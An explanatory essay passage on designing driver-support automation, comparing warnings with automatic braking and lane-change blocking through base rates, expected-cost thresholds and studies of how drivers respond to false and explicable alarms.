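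Careful drivers can cause the opposite problem, false detections. A driver who sees a fast car in the mirror and waits for it to pass may look several times, and a system that counts glances will classify this as a strong intention to change lanes. False detections would then be most common in (NA, U), where they lead to the most needless support. Itoh proposes that the system stay quiet if the driver appears aware of the approaching vehicle. But frequent mirror checks would then be evidence both that the driver is about to change lanes and that the driver does not need help.

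Distraction makes a driver's intent even harder to infer. *Toward inference of driver's lane-change intent under cognitive distraction* (Zhou, Itoh and Inagaki, 2010) reports a simulator experiment in which intent was harder to detect when drivers were given a second mental task. Distracted drivers are presumably among those who most need the support.

Gaze data still helps more recent methods, which use machine learning. In *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025), a model that predicted the driver's next manoeuvre was right 68% of the time without gaze data and up to 75% with it. These figures cover several kinds of manoeuvre, so they are not estimates of P("A"|A).

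Other methods infer intent from the vehicle's movement, and they work better close to the manoeuvre. *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) measures this with macro F1, a score out of one that falls when a method misses manoeuvres or predicts ones that do not happen. On straight roads the score was 0.951 one second ahead and 0.887 three seconds ahead. Around motorway ramps it fell from 0.939 at one second to 0.853 at three. One reason is that drivers near ramps adjust their plans as gaps change, so a driver may intend to change lanes three seconds ahead but give up the idea two seconds later.

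Waiting therefore reduces false detections, but it has the same disadvantage for the warning design as in the braking model. Hard protection can wait until the wheel starts to turn.

### When swerving is the only escape

In the second part of his 2018 essay, Inagaki describes a driver following a tanker full of petrol. The tanker brakes too suddenly for the driver to stop in time. The driver can avoid it only by swerving into the next lane, where another car is approaching from behind, and has no time to look. If hard protection has locked the wheel, the driver doesn't understand what is happening, tries to turn it further and hits the tanker. Under soft protection, the driver can force the wheel round and risk a collision with the approaching car.

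The lane-change model would count the locked wheel as a success. The next lane is unsafe and the driver is steering into it, so the state is (A, U), and Equation (11) counts a blocked lane change in that state as a prevented accident. U covers only the danger of changing lanes, so the model leaves out any danger of staying in the current lane.

Hard and soft protection would cause equal numbers of accidents if such emergencies made up one in six lane changes into danger. This assumes that drivers who need to swerve always push through soft protection and always escape, which favours soft protection. Hard protection makes 85.5% of these drivers crash, but in ordinary dangerous lane changes it prevents 85.5% of accidents, against 68.4% for soft protection. The true share of emergencies is probably far lower than one in six, so hard protection would still prevent more accidents overall, although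 this calculation gives a side collision the same weight as running into a petrol tanker.

Whether the system blocks the swerve also depends on how it detects intent. A system that relied on mirror glances would probably not block it, because the driver never looked, but one triggered by the steering angle, like Muslim and Itoh's, could. Waiting for the wheel to turn reduces false detections in normal driving but makes the system more likely to block a swerve like this one.

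Inagaki objects to hard protection because the machine cannot tell why the driver is steering. The driver may not have seen the approaching car, may have seen it and thought it far enough away, or may be avoiding something ahead. A driver who acts on a false belief about the traffic is making a mistake, in the sense that the action is intended but the plan is wrong. Inagaki thinks such mistakes cannot be identified reliably from outside, and so prefers soft protection for lane changes, while accepting that some real mistakes will then end in accidents.

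A slip is different because the person does something they did not intend. Inagaki's example is a driver in a car park who means to brake but presses the accelerator hard. The machine can infer that the driver does not want to accelerate, so Inagaki accepts hard protection that prevents the acceleration and applies the brakes. A car that also monitored the road ahead could solve part of the lane-change problem by releasing the block whenever braking could no longer prevent a collision, but it could misjudge when that was the case.

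Young, Stanton and Harris (2007), in *Driving automation*, raise a similar objection to automatic speed limiters. A driver who meets an oncoming car while overtaking may need to exceed the speed limit briefly to get clear, and a limiter could prevent this. They argue that hard protection is appropriate only where the right response does not depend on context, as with anti-lock brakes.

Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about the same choice. Airbus's computer-controlled aircraft do not let pilots exceed 2.5 G, or two and a half times the force of gravity, whereas pilots of the Boeing 777 can do so by pulling harder. In *Safety in Avionics*, Evans (1999) describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell from 40,000 to 9,000 feet in two minutes in 1985. The aircraft underwent 5 G, which tore off parts of the tail, but the crew regained control and landed in San Francisco. Young and colleagues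 write that a limit the pilots could not override would have made the recovery impossible. John Lauber of Airbus told Evans that an Airbus would have given up height to keep its speed, and so would not have got into the dive.

Both may be right, since hard protection can make an emergency less likely but harder to escape. We cannot use the lane-change equations to weigh these effects against each other, because the equations start from a given state of the world and leave out how often that state occurs.

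## Putting in how often danger occurs and what errors cost

In the braking example, automatic braking prevents 94.1% of the accidents and an alarm prevents 65.8%, while both give inappropriate support in 0.099% of safe moments. Automatic braking is better on these figures alone, but to choose between the designs, a designer also needs to know how often danger occurs and how much harm each error does. Inagaki and Sheridan include neither. If safe moments are a hundred thousand times as common as those in which the driver misses a hard stop, a car with automatic braking makes about a hundred false stops for each accident it prevents. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a false stop does.

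### How often a trigger is correct

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) argued in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* that, because collisions are so rare, only a small proportion of alarms would signal a real one, even with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. They were writing when cheap, reliable radar was making collision warnings practical.

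Bayes' rule gives the proportion. By the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) equals both P(B|A) × P(A) and P(A|B) × P(B). Setting these equal and dividing gives, for the braking system:

P(U, NA | trigger) = P(trigger | U, NA) × P(U, NA) / P(trigger)

P(trigger) is the total over all states of the world: the chance of a trigger in each state, multiplied by that state's base rate.

Suppose the car monitors a million moments of driving. In 1,000 of them, the car ahead brakes hard. The driver responds in 990 of those but not in the other 10. In the remaining 999,000 moments, the road is safe and the driver is not braking. These counts are illustrative, like the error rates.

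| True state | Moments | Chance of a trigger | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| (U, NA) | 10 | 0.9405 | 9.4 correct |
| (U, A) | 990 | 0.0095 | 9.4 unnecessary |
| (S, NA) | 999,000 | 0.00099 | 989 inappropriate |

Of about 1,008 triggers, 9.4 (0.9%) are correct. The road is unsafe in about 19, but in half of those the driver is already braking, so the trigger is not counted as correct.

Whether a driver could tolerate 989 false triggers depends on how long a moment lasts. If each moment lasts a minute, the million moments cover about 16,700 hours of driving, and the car triggers falsely once every 17 hours. If each lasts a second, they cover 278 hours, and the car triggers falsely more than three times an hour. The designer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate and the base rates over the same unit of time.

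A machine that never missed a hard stop would raise the share of correct triggers only from 0.9% to about 1%. Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 8%. Even with no false alarms, only half the triggers would be correct, because drivers respond to 99% of hard stops and the machine misses 1% of those responses. To do better than half, the machine would have to detect the driver's braking more reliably.

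Air traffic controllers have the same problem. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that well over half the alarms from some systems for detecting conflicts between aircraft may be false. In a 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley argued that people often abandon automation because of false alarms, and that these often arise because designers ignored the base rate when balancing them against misses.

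Some alerts are almost always right. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control-room alert that signals when a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Going to inspect an empty container wastes 750 shekels, and cleaning one that still holds milk costs 5,040. When the operator agrees with the alert, the probability that the container is empty is 0.99997, so the expected cost is about 750 shekels for inspecting and about 0.15 for cleaning. The operator should start cleaning even if they think the container still holds milk. Since the operator should follow every alert, involving a person only adds delay, which makes this task a good candidate for support by action.

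The braking alarm is different because the driver can add information by looking at the road. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes an ideal operator who uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of danger after the machine's classification, then decides how much evidence of his or her own to require before acting. In the braking example, after a trigger, a safe road is about 105 times as likely as a hard stop the driver has missed. If the driver then looks up and sees what appears to be a hard stop, and that impression is 99 times as likely when the stop is real, the two possibilities become about equally likely.

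The ResQu model also gives an upper limit on how well a person and a machine can detect danger together. It measures each one's ability to tell danger from safety by a quantity called d′, which is zero for pure guessing. The highest possible d′ for the pair is √(d′² of the person + d′² of the machine), so a person with a d′ of 3 and a machine with a d′ of 4 can reach at most 5. A car that brakes by itself relies on the machine alone, so its d′ is 4. Warnings can therefore allow better detection than automatic braking, but the driver needs time to look.

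### Whether a person or a machine should detect failures

Expected value accounts for the costs of errors by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses it to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires the probabilities that the person and the machine will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, the costs of wrong decisions, and the benefits of right ones.

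Write p for the prior probability of a failure, m for a miss probability and f for a false alarm probability. Let V be the difference in value between detecting a failure and missing it, and K the difference between staying quiet and giving a false alarm. Comparing expected values on these inputs, the machine is the better choice if:

p × V × (m of person − m of machine) > (1 − p) × K × (f of machine − f of person)

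If the machine has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms, it is the better choice regardless of how often failures occur or how bad each error is. If it has fewer misses but more false alarms, the answer depends on p, the probability of a failure. As failures become rarer, the expected benefit of fewer misses shrinks towards zero, so the extra false alarms outweigh it unless a miss is vastly worse than a false alarm.

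In the braking example this comparison favours the driver, who misses 1% of hard stops and never brakes without reason, whereas the machine misses 5%. If only one of them could watch the road, it should be the driver. But a car can have both, and as a backup the machine catches more than nine in ten of the stops that the driver misses. The designer therefore has to decide what the backup should do when it detects danger. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also be used to compare modes of automation.

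Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. Minimax, a well-known alternative, means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't help much with braking, because the worst outcome of either design is a serious crash. A regulator could also set a limit on false stops and choose the design that prevents the most accidents within it. A limit of 100 false stops per million moments would rule out the example's automatic braking, however many accidents it prevented.

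### The break-even rule

The following rule combines Inagaki and Sheridan's probabilities with expected value. It is a new derivation, not one taken from either paper. Let L be the cost of an accident and k the extra cost of a false emergency stop over a false warning. If we ignore unnecessary support for the moment, action is better than warning when:

extra accidents prevented × L > inappropriate triggers × k

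Over the million moments, each design triggers correctly 9.4 times. Three in ten drivers do not respond to the alarm in time, so automatic intervention prevents 9.4 × 0.3 = 2.82 more accidents than a warning does. It also turns 989 false warnings into false stops. Automatic intervention is therefore better if an accident costs more than 989 / 2.82, or about 351, times the extra cost of a false stop over a false warning.

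Written in full, the rule has three factors:

L / k > [P(S, NA) / P(U, NA)] × [P("U"|S) / P("U"|U)] × [1 / (1 − r)]

The first is the ratio of safe moments to dangerous ones in which the driver does nothing (99,900 here). The second (0.00105) depends on the sensors, and the third (3.33) depends on the driver's response to warnings. The probability of correctly recognising a driver who is not braking, P("NA"|NA), cancels out because it affects correct and inappropriate triggers equally.

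The 351 is easier to interpret as a frequency. Suppose some false stops cause a rear-end collision as bad as the accident the brakes are meant to prevent, and the rest are no worse than a false alarm. Action is then better as long as fewer than one in 351 false stops causes a collision.

We can't tell from the complaints to NHTSA which side of this threshold real systems fall on. About one in 14 reports about Freightliner and Western Star trucks involved a crash, as did about one in 28 Honda complaints. Both rates are far above one in 351, but drivers are much more likely to report a false stop if it ended in a crash. The Tesla inquiry identified no collisions, but that braking was milder. A usable estimate would need a count of all false stops, including unreported ones.

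The break-even ratio changes as follows with the false alarm rate and the response probability:

| False alarms per safe moment | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,753 | 3,505 | 10,516 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 175 | 351 | 1,052 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18 | 35 | 105 |

Over this range the false alarm rate matters most, changing the ratio a hundredfold, while the response probability changes it sixfold. The response probability matters more as it approaches one. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the ratio by ten, because automatic braking adds little when warnings nearly always work.

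The base rate matters as much as the false alarm rate. If drivers failed to respond to 5 hard stops instead of 10, the ratio would double from 351 to about 701, so the same brakes could be worth fitting for inattentive drivers but not for careful ones. The hit probability matters much less. If the machine detected only 70% of the stops that drivers miss, as in the earlier example of correlated failures, the ratio would rise from 351 to 476.

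The ratio can rise sharply if the brakes do not always prevent the crash. If they succeed with probability e, then e − r replaces 1 − r in the rule. With r at 0.7, the ratio is 526 when e is 0.9 and 2,103 when e is 0.75. When e is no greater than r, no accident is costly enough to justify the extra harm. Even if unnecessary braking had the same extra cost as a false stop, the ratio would rise only from 351 to 354.

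The same rule applies to lane changes. Suppose one lane change in 1,000 is dangerous. With the earlier error rates, hard protection is better than a warning if the harm from an accident is more than about 70 times the extra harm from wrongly blocking a safe lane change. A driver who loses a safe gap usually just waits for another, so hard protection would easily meet this condition. A better objection to hard protection is that the calculation leaves out the rare emergency in which the driver has to swerve.

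### Choosing how sensitive to make the detector

So far the detector's sensitivity has been fixed, but a designer can usually adjust it. In *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, Nadler, Young and Fisher show how costs affect the choice of sensitivity for a system that warns city bus drivers about pedestrians. Their formula adds up the expected number of pedestrians struck after correct warnings, missed warnings and false alarms, and multiplies the total by the cost of a strike.

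In their example, a bus encounters 10 real threats and 100 harmless situations in 100 miles. A collision costs $2 million. The probability of a collision is 0.1% after a correct detection, 10% after a missed threat and 1% after a false alarm.

| Setting | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least sensitive | 8 | 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| Middle | 9 | 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
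| Most sensitive | 9.9 | 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

Moving from the least sensitive setting to the middle one catches one more threat and adds one more false alarm, which is clearly worthwhile. Moving to the most sensitive setting catches another 0.9 threats but adds 17 more false alarms. Catching those extra threats saves about $178,000, while the extra false alarms cost $340,000, so the designer should choose the middle setting.

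The numbers are only for demonstration, since even the best setting implies a strike about every 720 miles. The formula also uses the same strike probabilities at every setting, but Nadler and colleagues expect them to change because drivers will adapt to how often the alarm sounds.

They also question whether unnecessary warnings should count as a cost. They treat a warning as a hit when the driver has already seen the pedestrian, because the driver understands why the alarm sounded. Källhammer and colleagues, whom they cite, suggest that these warnings are useful practice, because real collisions are too rare for drivers to learn what the alarm means. In one survey they cite, 61% of drivers had received warnings when they saw no risk of a crash, but only 12% agreed that this was annoying. If false warnings are nearly harmless, the extra cost of a false stop over a false warning is close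 to the stop's full cost, which slightly favours warning.

### Doing nothing, alerting or acting

A machine that can estimate the probability of danger can respond differently to different triggers. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes how to decide when a program should do nothing, ask the user or act. The program was LookOut, a Microsoft research system that read a user's open email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then leave the user alone, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

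Horvitz assigns a utility, a measure of value from zero to one, to each of four outcomes: the program acts or does not act, when the user does or does not have the goal. The expected utility of acting is:

p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

Here p is the probability that the user has the goal. The formula for not acting has the same form. The two are equal at a threshold, p*, and the program should act only above it. Solving for the threshold gives:

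p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + benefit of acting rightly)

Harm and benefit are both measured relative to doing nothing. If opening an unwanted appointment window does the user one unit of harm and opening a wanted one brings three units of benefit, the program should act when p, the probability that the user wants the window, is above 1/4.

The system can also ask the user whether to act. A question usually bothers a user who doesn't want the service less than an unwanted action would, but it is usually slower than simply acting when the user does want it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the service is intermediate, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting.

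For braking, the middle option is a warning. Suppose a false warning carries a loss of 1 unit, a false stop 100 and an accident 20,000, and let r be 0.7. Let p now be the probability that the state is (U, NA) rather than (S, NA).

- Warning is better than doing nothing if p × r × 20,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 1. This holds once p exceeds about 1 in 14,000.
- Action is better than warning if p × (1 − r) × 20,000 is greater than (1 − p) × 99. This holds once p exceeds about 1.6%.

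In the example, the average trigger has a 0.9% chance of being correct, which falls between the two thresholds, so the car should warn. The break-even rule gives the same answer, because an accident costs 202 times the extra cost of a false stop, less than the 351 times needed to justify braking. If the false alarm rate fell to 1 in 10,000, about 8% of triggers would be correct and the car should brake.

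The two conditions imply that warning is best at some probabilities only if a false warning does less than r times as much harm as a false stop. A false collision alarm easily meets this requirement. A warning that people rarely heed, or that disturbs them almost as much as the intervention would, may not meet it. If it doesn't, the machine should either intervene or do nothing.

The 0.9% is also only an average. Suppose the machine can sort its triggers by the strength of the evidence into a strong group, with 7 correct triggers and 80 false ones, and a weak group, with 2.4 correct and 909 false. Strong triggers are then correct 8% of the time and weak ones 0.3% of the time. Braking on the strong triggers and warning on the weak ones costs about 23,300 units in false stops, false warnings and accidents that drivers fail to avoid after a warning, compared with about 57,400 for warning every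 time and 98,900 for braking every time. A car that can do both should therefore outperform either of the designs that Inagaki and Sheridan compare, if its probabilities are reliable.

Reliable probabilities require correct base rates. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. If scheduling emails make up a smaller share of a real inbox, a classifier trained on such a sample will tend to overestimate p unless someone corrects for the difference. LookOut kept learning from each user's behaviour, which could reduce the error.

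The thresholds also change with the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action costs more when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a missed opportunity costs more when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. In a car, the cost of a false stop depends on whether anyone is following. If the road behind is empty and a false stop costs 11 units instead of 100, the threshold for braking falls from 1.6% to about 0.17%. The car should then brake on evidence that would justify only a warning if there were traffic behind it.

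LookOut lets users state their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Setting a threshold directly still implies how bad one error is relative to the other. If r is 0.7, a driver who wanted the car to brake only when it was 99% sure of a danger the driver had missed would be treating a false stop as about 30 times as bad as an accident, a ratio few people would accept if they saw it written down.

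### Thresholds in software agents and robots

Designers of software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, now use similar rules. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent built on a language model either acts on its own prediction or passes the decision to a person. The best threshold for acting is a probability of being right equal to one minus the ratio of the cost of the person's time to the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as the person's time, the threshold is 90%. Any systematic bias in the agent's confidence raises the expected cost. For example, an agent that overestimates its chance of being right by ten percentage points would start acting when its true chance is only 80%.

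That model includes a cost for the person's time but not for their mistakes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) includes both. After a failure, a robot can carry out the repair that fits its own diagnosis or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. Suppose asking costs 3 units. If the robot's diagnoses are right 40% of the time, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% accuracy the costs are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The robot should ask if its accuracy is below 59%. This threshold rises to 82% when asking costs 1 unit and falls to 24% when asking costs 6. When asking costs 10, the robot should never ask, however inaccurate its diagnoses are.

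An agent's confidence may also combine several separate judgments. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers voice assistants, which have to judge whether someone was speaking to them, who it was and what the person said. With 95% confidence in each judgment, the probability that all three are right is only about 86%. If a clarifying question always settles the matter, and its inconvenience is 0.3 times the benefit of a correct action, then 86% is too low to act without asking when a wrong action would do harm of more than about 1.1 times that benefit.

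A fixed confidence threshold cannot suit decisions with very different stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead had language-model agents compare the expected gain from asking the user each question with the burden on the user. In four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds.

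### Harms that fall on different people

All these rules add costs together without regard to who bears them. On a city bus, pedestrians benefit when the driver brakes hard, but standing passengers may fall. Nadler and colleagues mention this danger, but their formula includes only the cost of pedestrian strikes. With their figures, the most sensitive setting is $16,200 cheaper than the least sensitive and gives 18 more false alarms. If each false alarm caused an average of more than $900 of harm to passengers, the least sensitive setting would become the cheaper of the two, though the middle setting would still be the cheapest overall.

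The choice is harder for emergency braking in cars. Suppose one false stop in 500 causes a rear-end collision as bad as the accident the brakes are meant to prevent. Over the million moments, automatic braking prevents 2.8 more accidents than a warning does and causes about 2.0, so it has the better expected value, with about 0.8 fewer accidents overall. But the people in the collisions it causes, some of them in other cars, would have been unharmed if the car had only given a warning.

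One defence of simply adding up the accidents is that nearly everyone on the road is sometimes the driver who needs the brakes and sometimes the driver behind, so over many years most people would gain from a system that reduces the total. This defence is weaker for motorcyclists, who are more exposed in a collision and may never own a vehicle with the system. It also assumes that harm a machine causes counts the same as harm it fails to prevent. Someone who gave accidents the machine causes 1.5 times the weight would choose the warning in this example, because 2.0 × 1.5 = 3.0, which is more than 2.8.

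A manufacturer may also weigh the two errors differently. If it expects to pay for collisions caused by false stops but not for those that happen after a driver fails to act on a warning, it has a reason to prefer warnings even where automatic braking would prevent more accidents. A regulator trying to minimize total harm would have to count harm to everyone, including people who did not buy the car.

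Some designs rule out certain actions however large their expected benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's approach to software agents that offer help without waiting for a request. These agents choose whether to stay silent, ask, assist or act, but only among actions that the user has authorised and that keep the risk of severe harm below a limit. A driver can authorise automatic braking by leaving it switched on, but cannot authorise it for the people in the car behind. For them, the nearest equivalent to authorisation is a legal limit on how often the system may brake without cause.

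## Estimating whether people will respond to a warning

Most of the earlier examples used an assumed response probability, r, of 0.7. In the braking example, a warning prevents 38% of the accidents if r is 0.4 and 85% if r is 0.9, so a designer needs to measure r. It also depends on the alarm, because drivers learn from experience whether an alarm is worth responding to.

### Five steps from alarm to response

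A driver who is looking away when the alarm sounds has to notice it, understand what it refers to, believe it, choose the right response and finish it in time. The response probability, r, is the product of the probabilities of these five steps, each conditional on the earlier ones succeeding. If each is 0.95, r is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77.

Kaß (2019), in *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving*, points out that drivers usually notice urgent alarms because designers make them conspicuous, so the response depends mainly on what the driver then decides. The driver combines the alarm with what they can see and remember, checks whether it is valid if there is time, and picks the action with the best expected outcome. Checking takes time and effort. A louder alarm won't help a driver who already hears it but doesn't believe it or takes too long to check it.

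### Estimating r from driving records

Kaß describes two studies that recorded everyday driving in cars with forward collision alarms. General Motors (2005) analysed 137,000 miles driven by 96 people. When the car ahead stayed in the same lane, the drivers braked after 88% of alarms. Flannagan and colleagues (2016) followed almost 2,000 drivers for a year. These drivers braked after 76% to 81% of alarms when the car ahead was stopped or slowing. When one of the two cars soon turned off or changed lanes, which ended the conflict, drivers braked after only 30% of alarms in the first study and 19% in the second.

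These figures do not mean that r is about 0.8. Some of the drivers would have braked without the alarm, and a record that a driver braked doesn't show that the braking was early or hard enough. Let q be the share of drivers who brake in time with an alarm and b the share who would do so without one. If the alarm never stops anyone from braking who would otherwise have done so, the response probability among the remaining drivers is:

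r = (q − b) / (1 − b)

If q is 0.8, r is 0.6 when b is 0.5 but only 0.33 when b is 0.7. To estimate b, a designer needs a comparison group whose cars detect the same dangers but don't warn the driver.

### The alarm and the person as one detector

On flight decks and in power station control rooms, an automatic monitor alerts a person, who can examine the data and then accept or reject the alarm. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled the monitor and the person as a single detection system. Designers usually chose the alarm threshold that best balanced detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best for the monitor and the person together.

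The argument uses signal detection theory, which also supplies the d′ measure of how well a detector tells danger from safety. A person calls a situation dangerous when the evidence is at least β times as likely to arise in danger as in safety. Without an alarm system, the best value is:

β = [P(S) / P(U)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) shows how a person with such an aid should adjust β. After an alarm, the person should multiply β by P("U"|S) / P("U"|U), which lowers it. After silence, the person should multiply β by P("S"|S) / P("S"|U), which raises it.

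In their example, the person and the alarm each have a d′ of 1. Danger and safety are equally likely, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss, so β should be 0.5 without an alarm system. With an alarm that detects 79% of dangers and sounds in 42% of safe situations, β should be about 0.27 when the alarm sounds and 1.37 when it doesn't.

The same equations show why the two thresholds differ. Suppose there are 500 dangerous and 500 safe situations, with a penalty of 1 unit for each false alarm and 2 for each miss. The table compares the best threshold for the alarm alone with a stricter one, assuming the person adjusts β perfectly.

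| Alarm threshold | Dangers detected | False alarms in safe situations | Cost, alarm alone | Cost, alarm and person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the alarm alone | 88% | 58% | 405 | 349 |
| Stricter | 79% | 42% | 422 | 345 |

The stricter threshold makes the alarm a worse detector, but the alarm and the person together do better, though only by about 1%, because the person catches some of the dangers that the alarm now misses. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains in practice, because real operators have other work and their workload affects how they monitor. Unlike a perfect user, a busy operator cannot discount many false alarms without performing worse.

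The argument for a stricter threshold is weaker in the braking scene. A driver looking at a phone does not see the road until something makes them look up, so they cannot compensate if the alarm fails to sound.

Real people also adjust β less than they should. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave too little weight to accurate aids and too much to worthless ones. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* likewise notes that people tend to disregard imperfect aids even when the advice might help. Disregarding the aid can badly hurt performance when the machine is a much better detector than the person. If the machine's d′ is 2 and the person's is 1, the pair can reach at most about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. A person who trusts the machine too little will bring the pair below what the machine could do alone. That is a good argument for support by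 action in such cases, at least where false interventions do little harm.

### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting on the alarm when it sounds, and reliance is trusting all is well when it is silent. In his account, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce reliance, so people spend more time watching for danger themselves and do their other work less well. Compliance helps determine r, and reliance affects how often a driver is looking away before an alarm sounds.

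*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these alarms caught every failure but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

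As Meyer's account predicts, students with the miss-prone alarm responded to true alarms about as quickly (0.37 seconds) as those with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). False alarms did more harm. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to true ones, longer than students with no alarm took to notice the same failures (0.91 seconds). The false-alarm group also tracked the target less well than the perfect-alarm group even while the alarm was silent, so false alarms had reduced reliance too. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms so readily that they come to regard the whole system as unreliable.

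The students with frequent false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alarms, but they responded later, apparently because they checked the gauge first. On average they took 1.28 seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group. A driver who braked that much later at 100 km/h would travel about 36 metres further before starting to brake. Counting only how many drivers eventually respond would miss most of this effect. The exact times are uncertain, though, because each group had only about eight students.

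A designer can probably accept a few more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, as long as most alarms remain true. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, gave student pilots a tracking task and an alert for conflicts with other aircraft. When they lowered the alert's threshold, pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and did better at tracking. The change cut misses from 10 to 4 and raised false alarms from 10 to 16, so the share of alerts that were false rose only from 22% to 28%. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, by comparison, 44% of the alarms in the false-alarm group were false.

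### How reliable an aid must be

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 16 studies to find how reliable an aid must be before it helps. Reliability here means the share of the aid's judgments, counting both alarms and silences, that are correct. According to *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), Wickens and Dixon scored 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one, giving a positive score if the aid significantly helped and a negative one if it significantly hurt. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%, so below about 70% an aid was more likely to hurt than to help.

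Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration, using effect sizes instead of statistical significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated a crossover of 65%, with an interval from 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies, both from the same research group, found that an aid did any harm. Without them there would have been no crossover to estimate, so the 70% figure is much less certain than its original interval suggests.

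It also cannot be applied to rare dangers. In the earlier example of a million moments of driving, the machine misjudges the traffic 1,049 times, so it is 99.9% reliable even though fewer than 1% of its triggers are correct. A machine that never detected anything would score slightly higher, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 hard stops.

The share of alarms that are true is a more useful measure for estimating r. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled experiments in which people did two tasks at once with an imperfect aid. On average, people acted on 44% of alarms without checking them. For every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were true, this rate rose by about 7.4 percentage points and the rate of checking fell by about 5.2 points.

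Driving experiments show a similar pattern. In *Alarm mistrust in automobiles*, Bliss and Acton (2003) had 70 people drive a simulator with collision alarms that were 50%, 75% or 100% reliable. Drivers reacted and swerved significantly better when the alarms were more reliable. But some still crashed after reliable alarms, so a driver can believe an alarm and still fail at a later step.

### False alarms that drivers can explain

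Drivers' responses to an alarm depend partly on whether its mistakes make sense to them, not only on how often it is right. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. Each driver met 5 events that required a response and 12 harmless ones, such as a car edging into the lane at a junction and stopping. One group had no alarm, and another had an accurate alarm that sounded only for the 5 real dangers. The other two groups each heard 17 alarms, 12 of them mistaken. In one group the mistaken alarms coincided with the harmless events, while in the other they sounded apparently at random, 100 metres before or after an event.

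Lees and Lee call the alarms for harmless events "unnecessary". In Inagaki and Sheridan's terms, these alarms are closer to inappropriate support, because the machine treats a safe situation as unsafe. They are called explicable alarms here to avoid confusion.

| | Explicable alarms | Random alarms | Accurate alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were true | 29% | 29% | 100% |
| Braking after a mistaken alarm | 82% | 35% | none given |
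| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

The first two groups had equally unreliable alarms but responded differently to real dangers. In four of these dangers, drivers who had received explicable alarms braked more often than those with the accurate alarm. Drivers who had received random alarms slowed down less and were more likely to have to swerve.

Among drivers who were also doing a task on a touch screen, those with any of the three alarms, even random ones, lifted their foot from the accelerator sooner than those with none. None of the alarms made a significant difference in the fifth danger, when a parked car suddenly pulled out.

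The benefit of explicable alarms may not last. Drivers in this experiment could not tell whether the other car would stop, so braking was sensible. On real roads, drivers can often foresee that a conflict will resolve itself, and Kaß suggests that they also learn which situations set off needless alarms. This would explain why they braked after only 19% to 30% of such alarms in the two road studies. In a three-week road study by Sullivan and colleagues (2008), cited by Kaß, drivers responded more slowly to a lane departure warning if the previous one had been needless.

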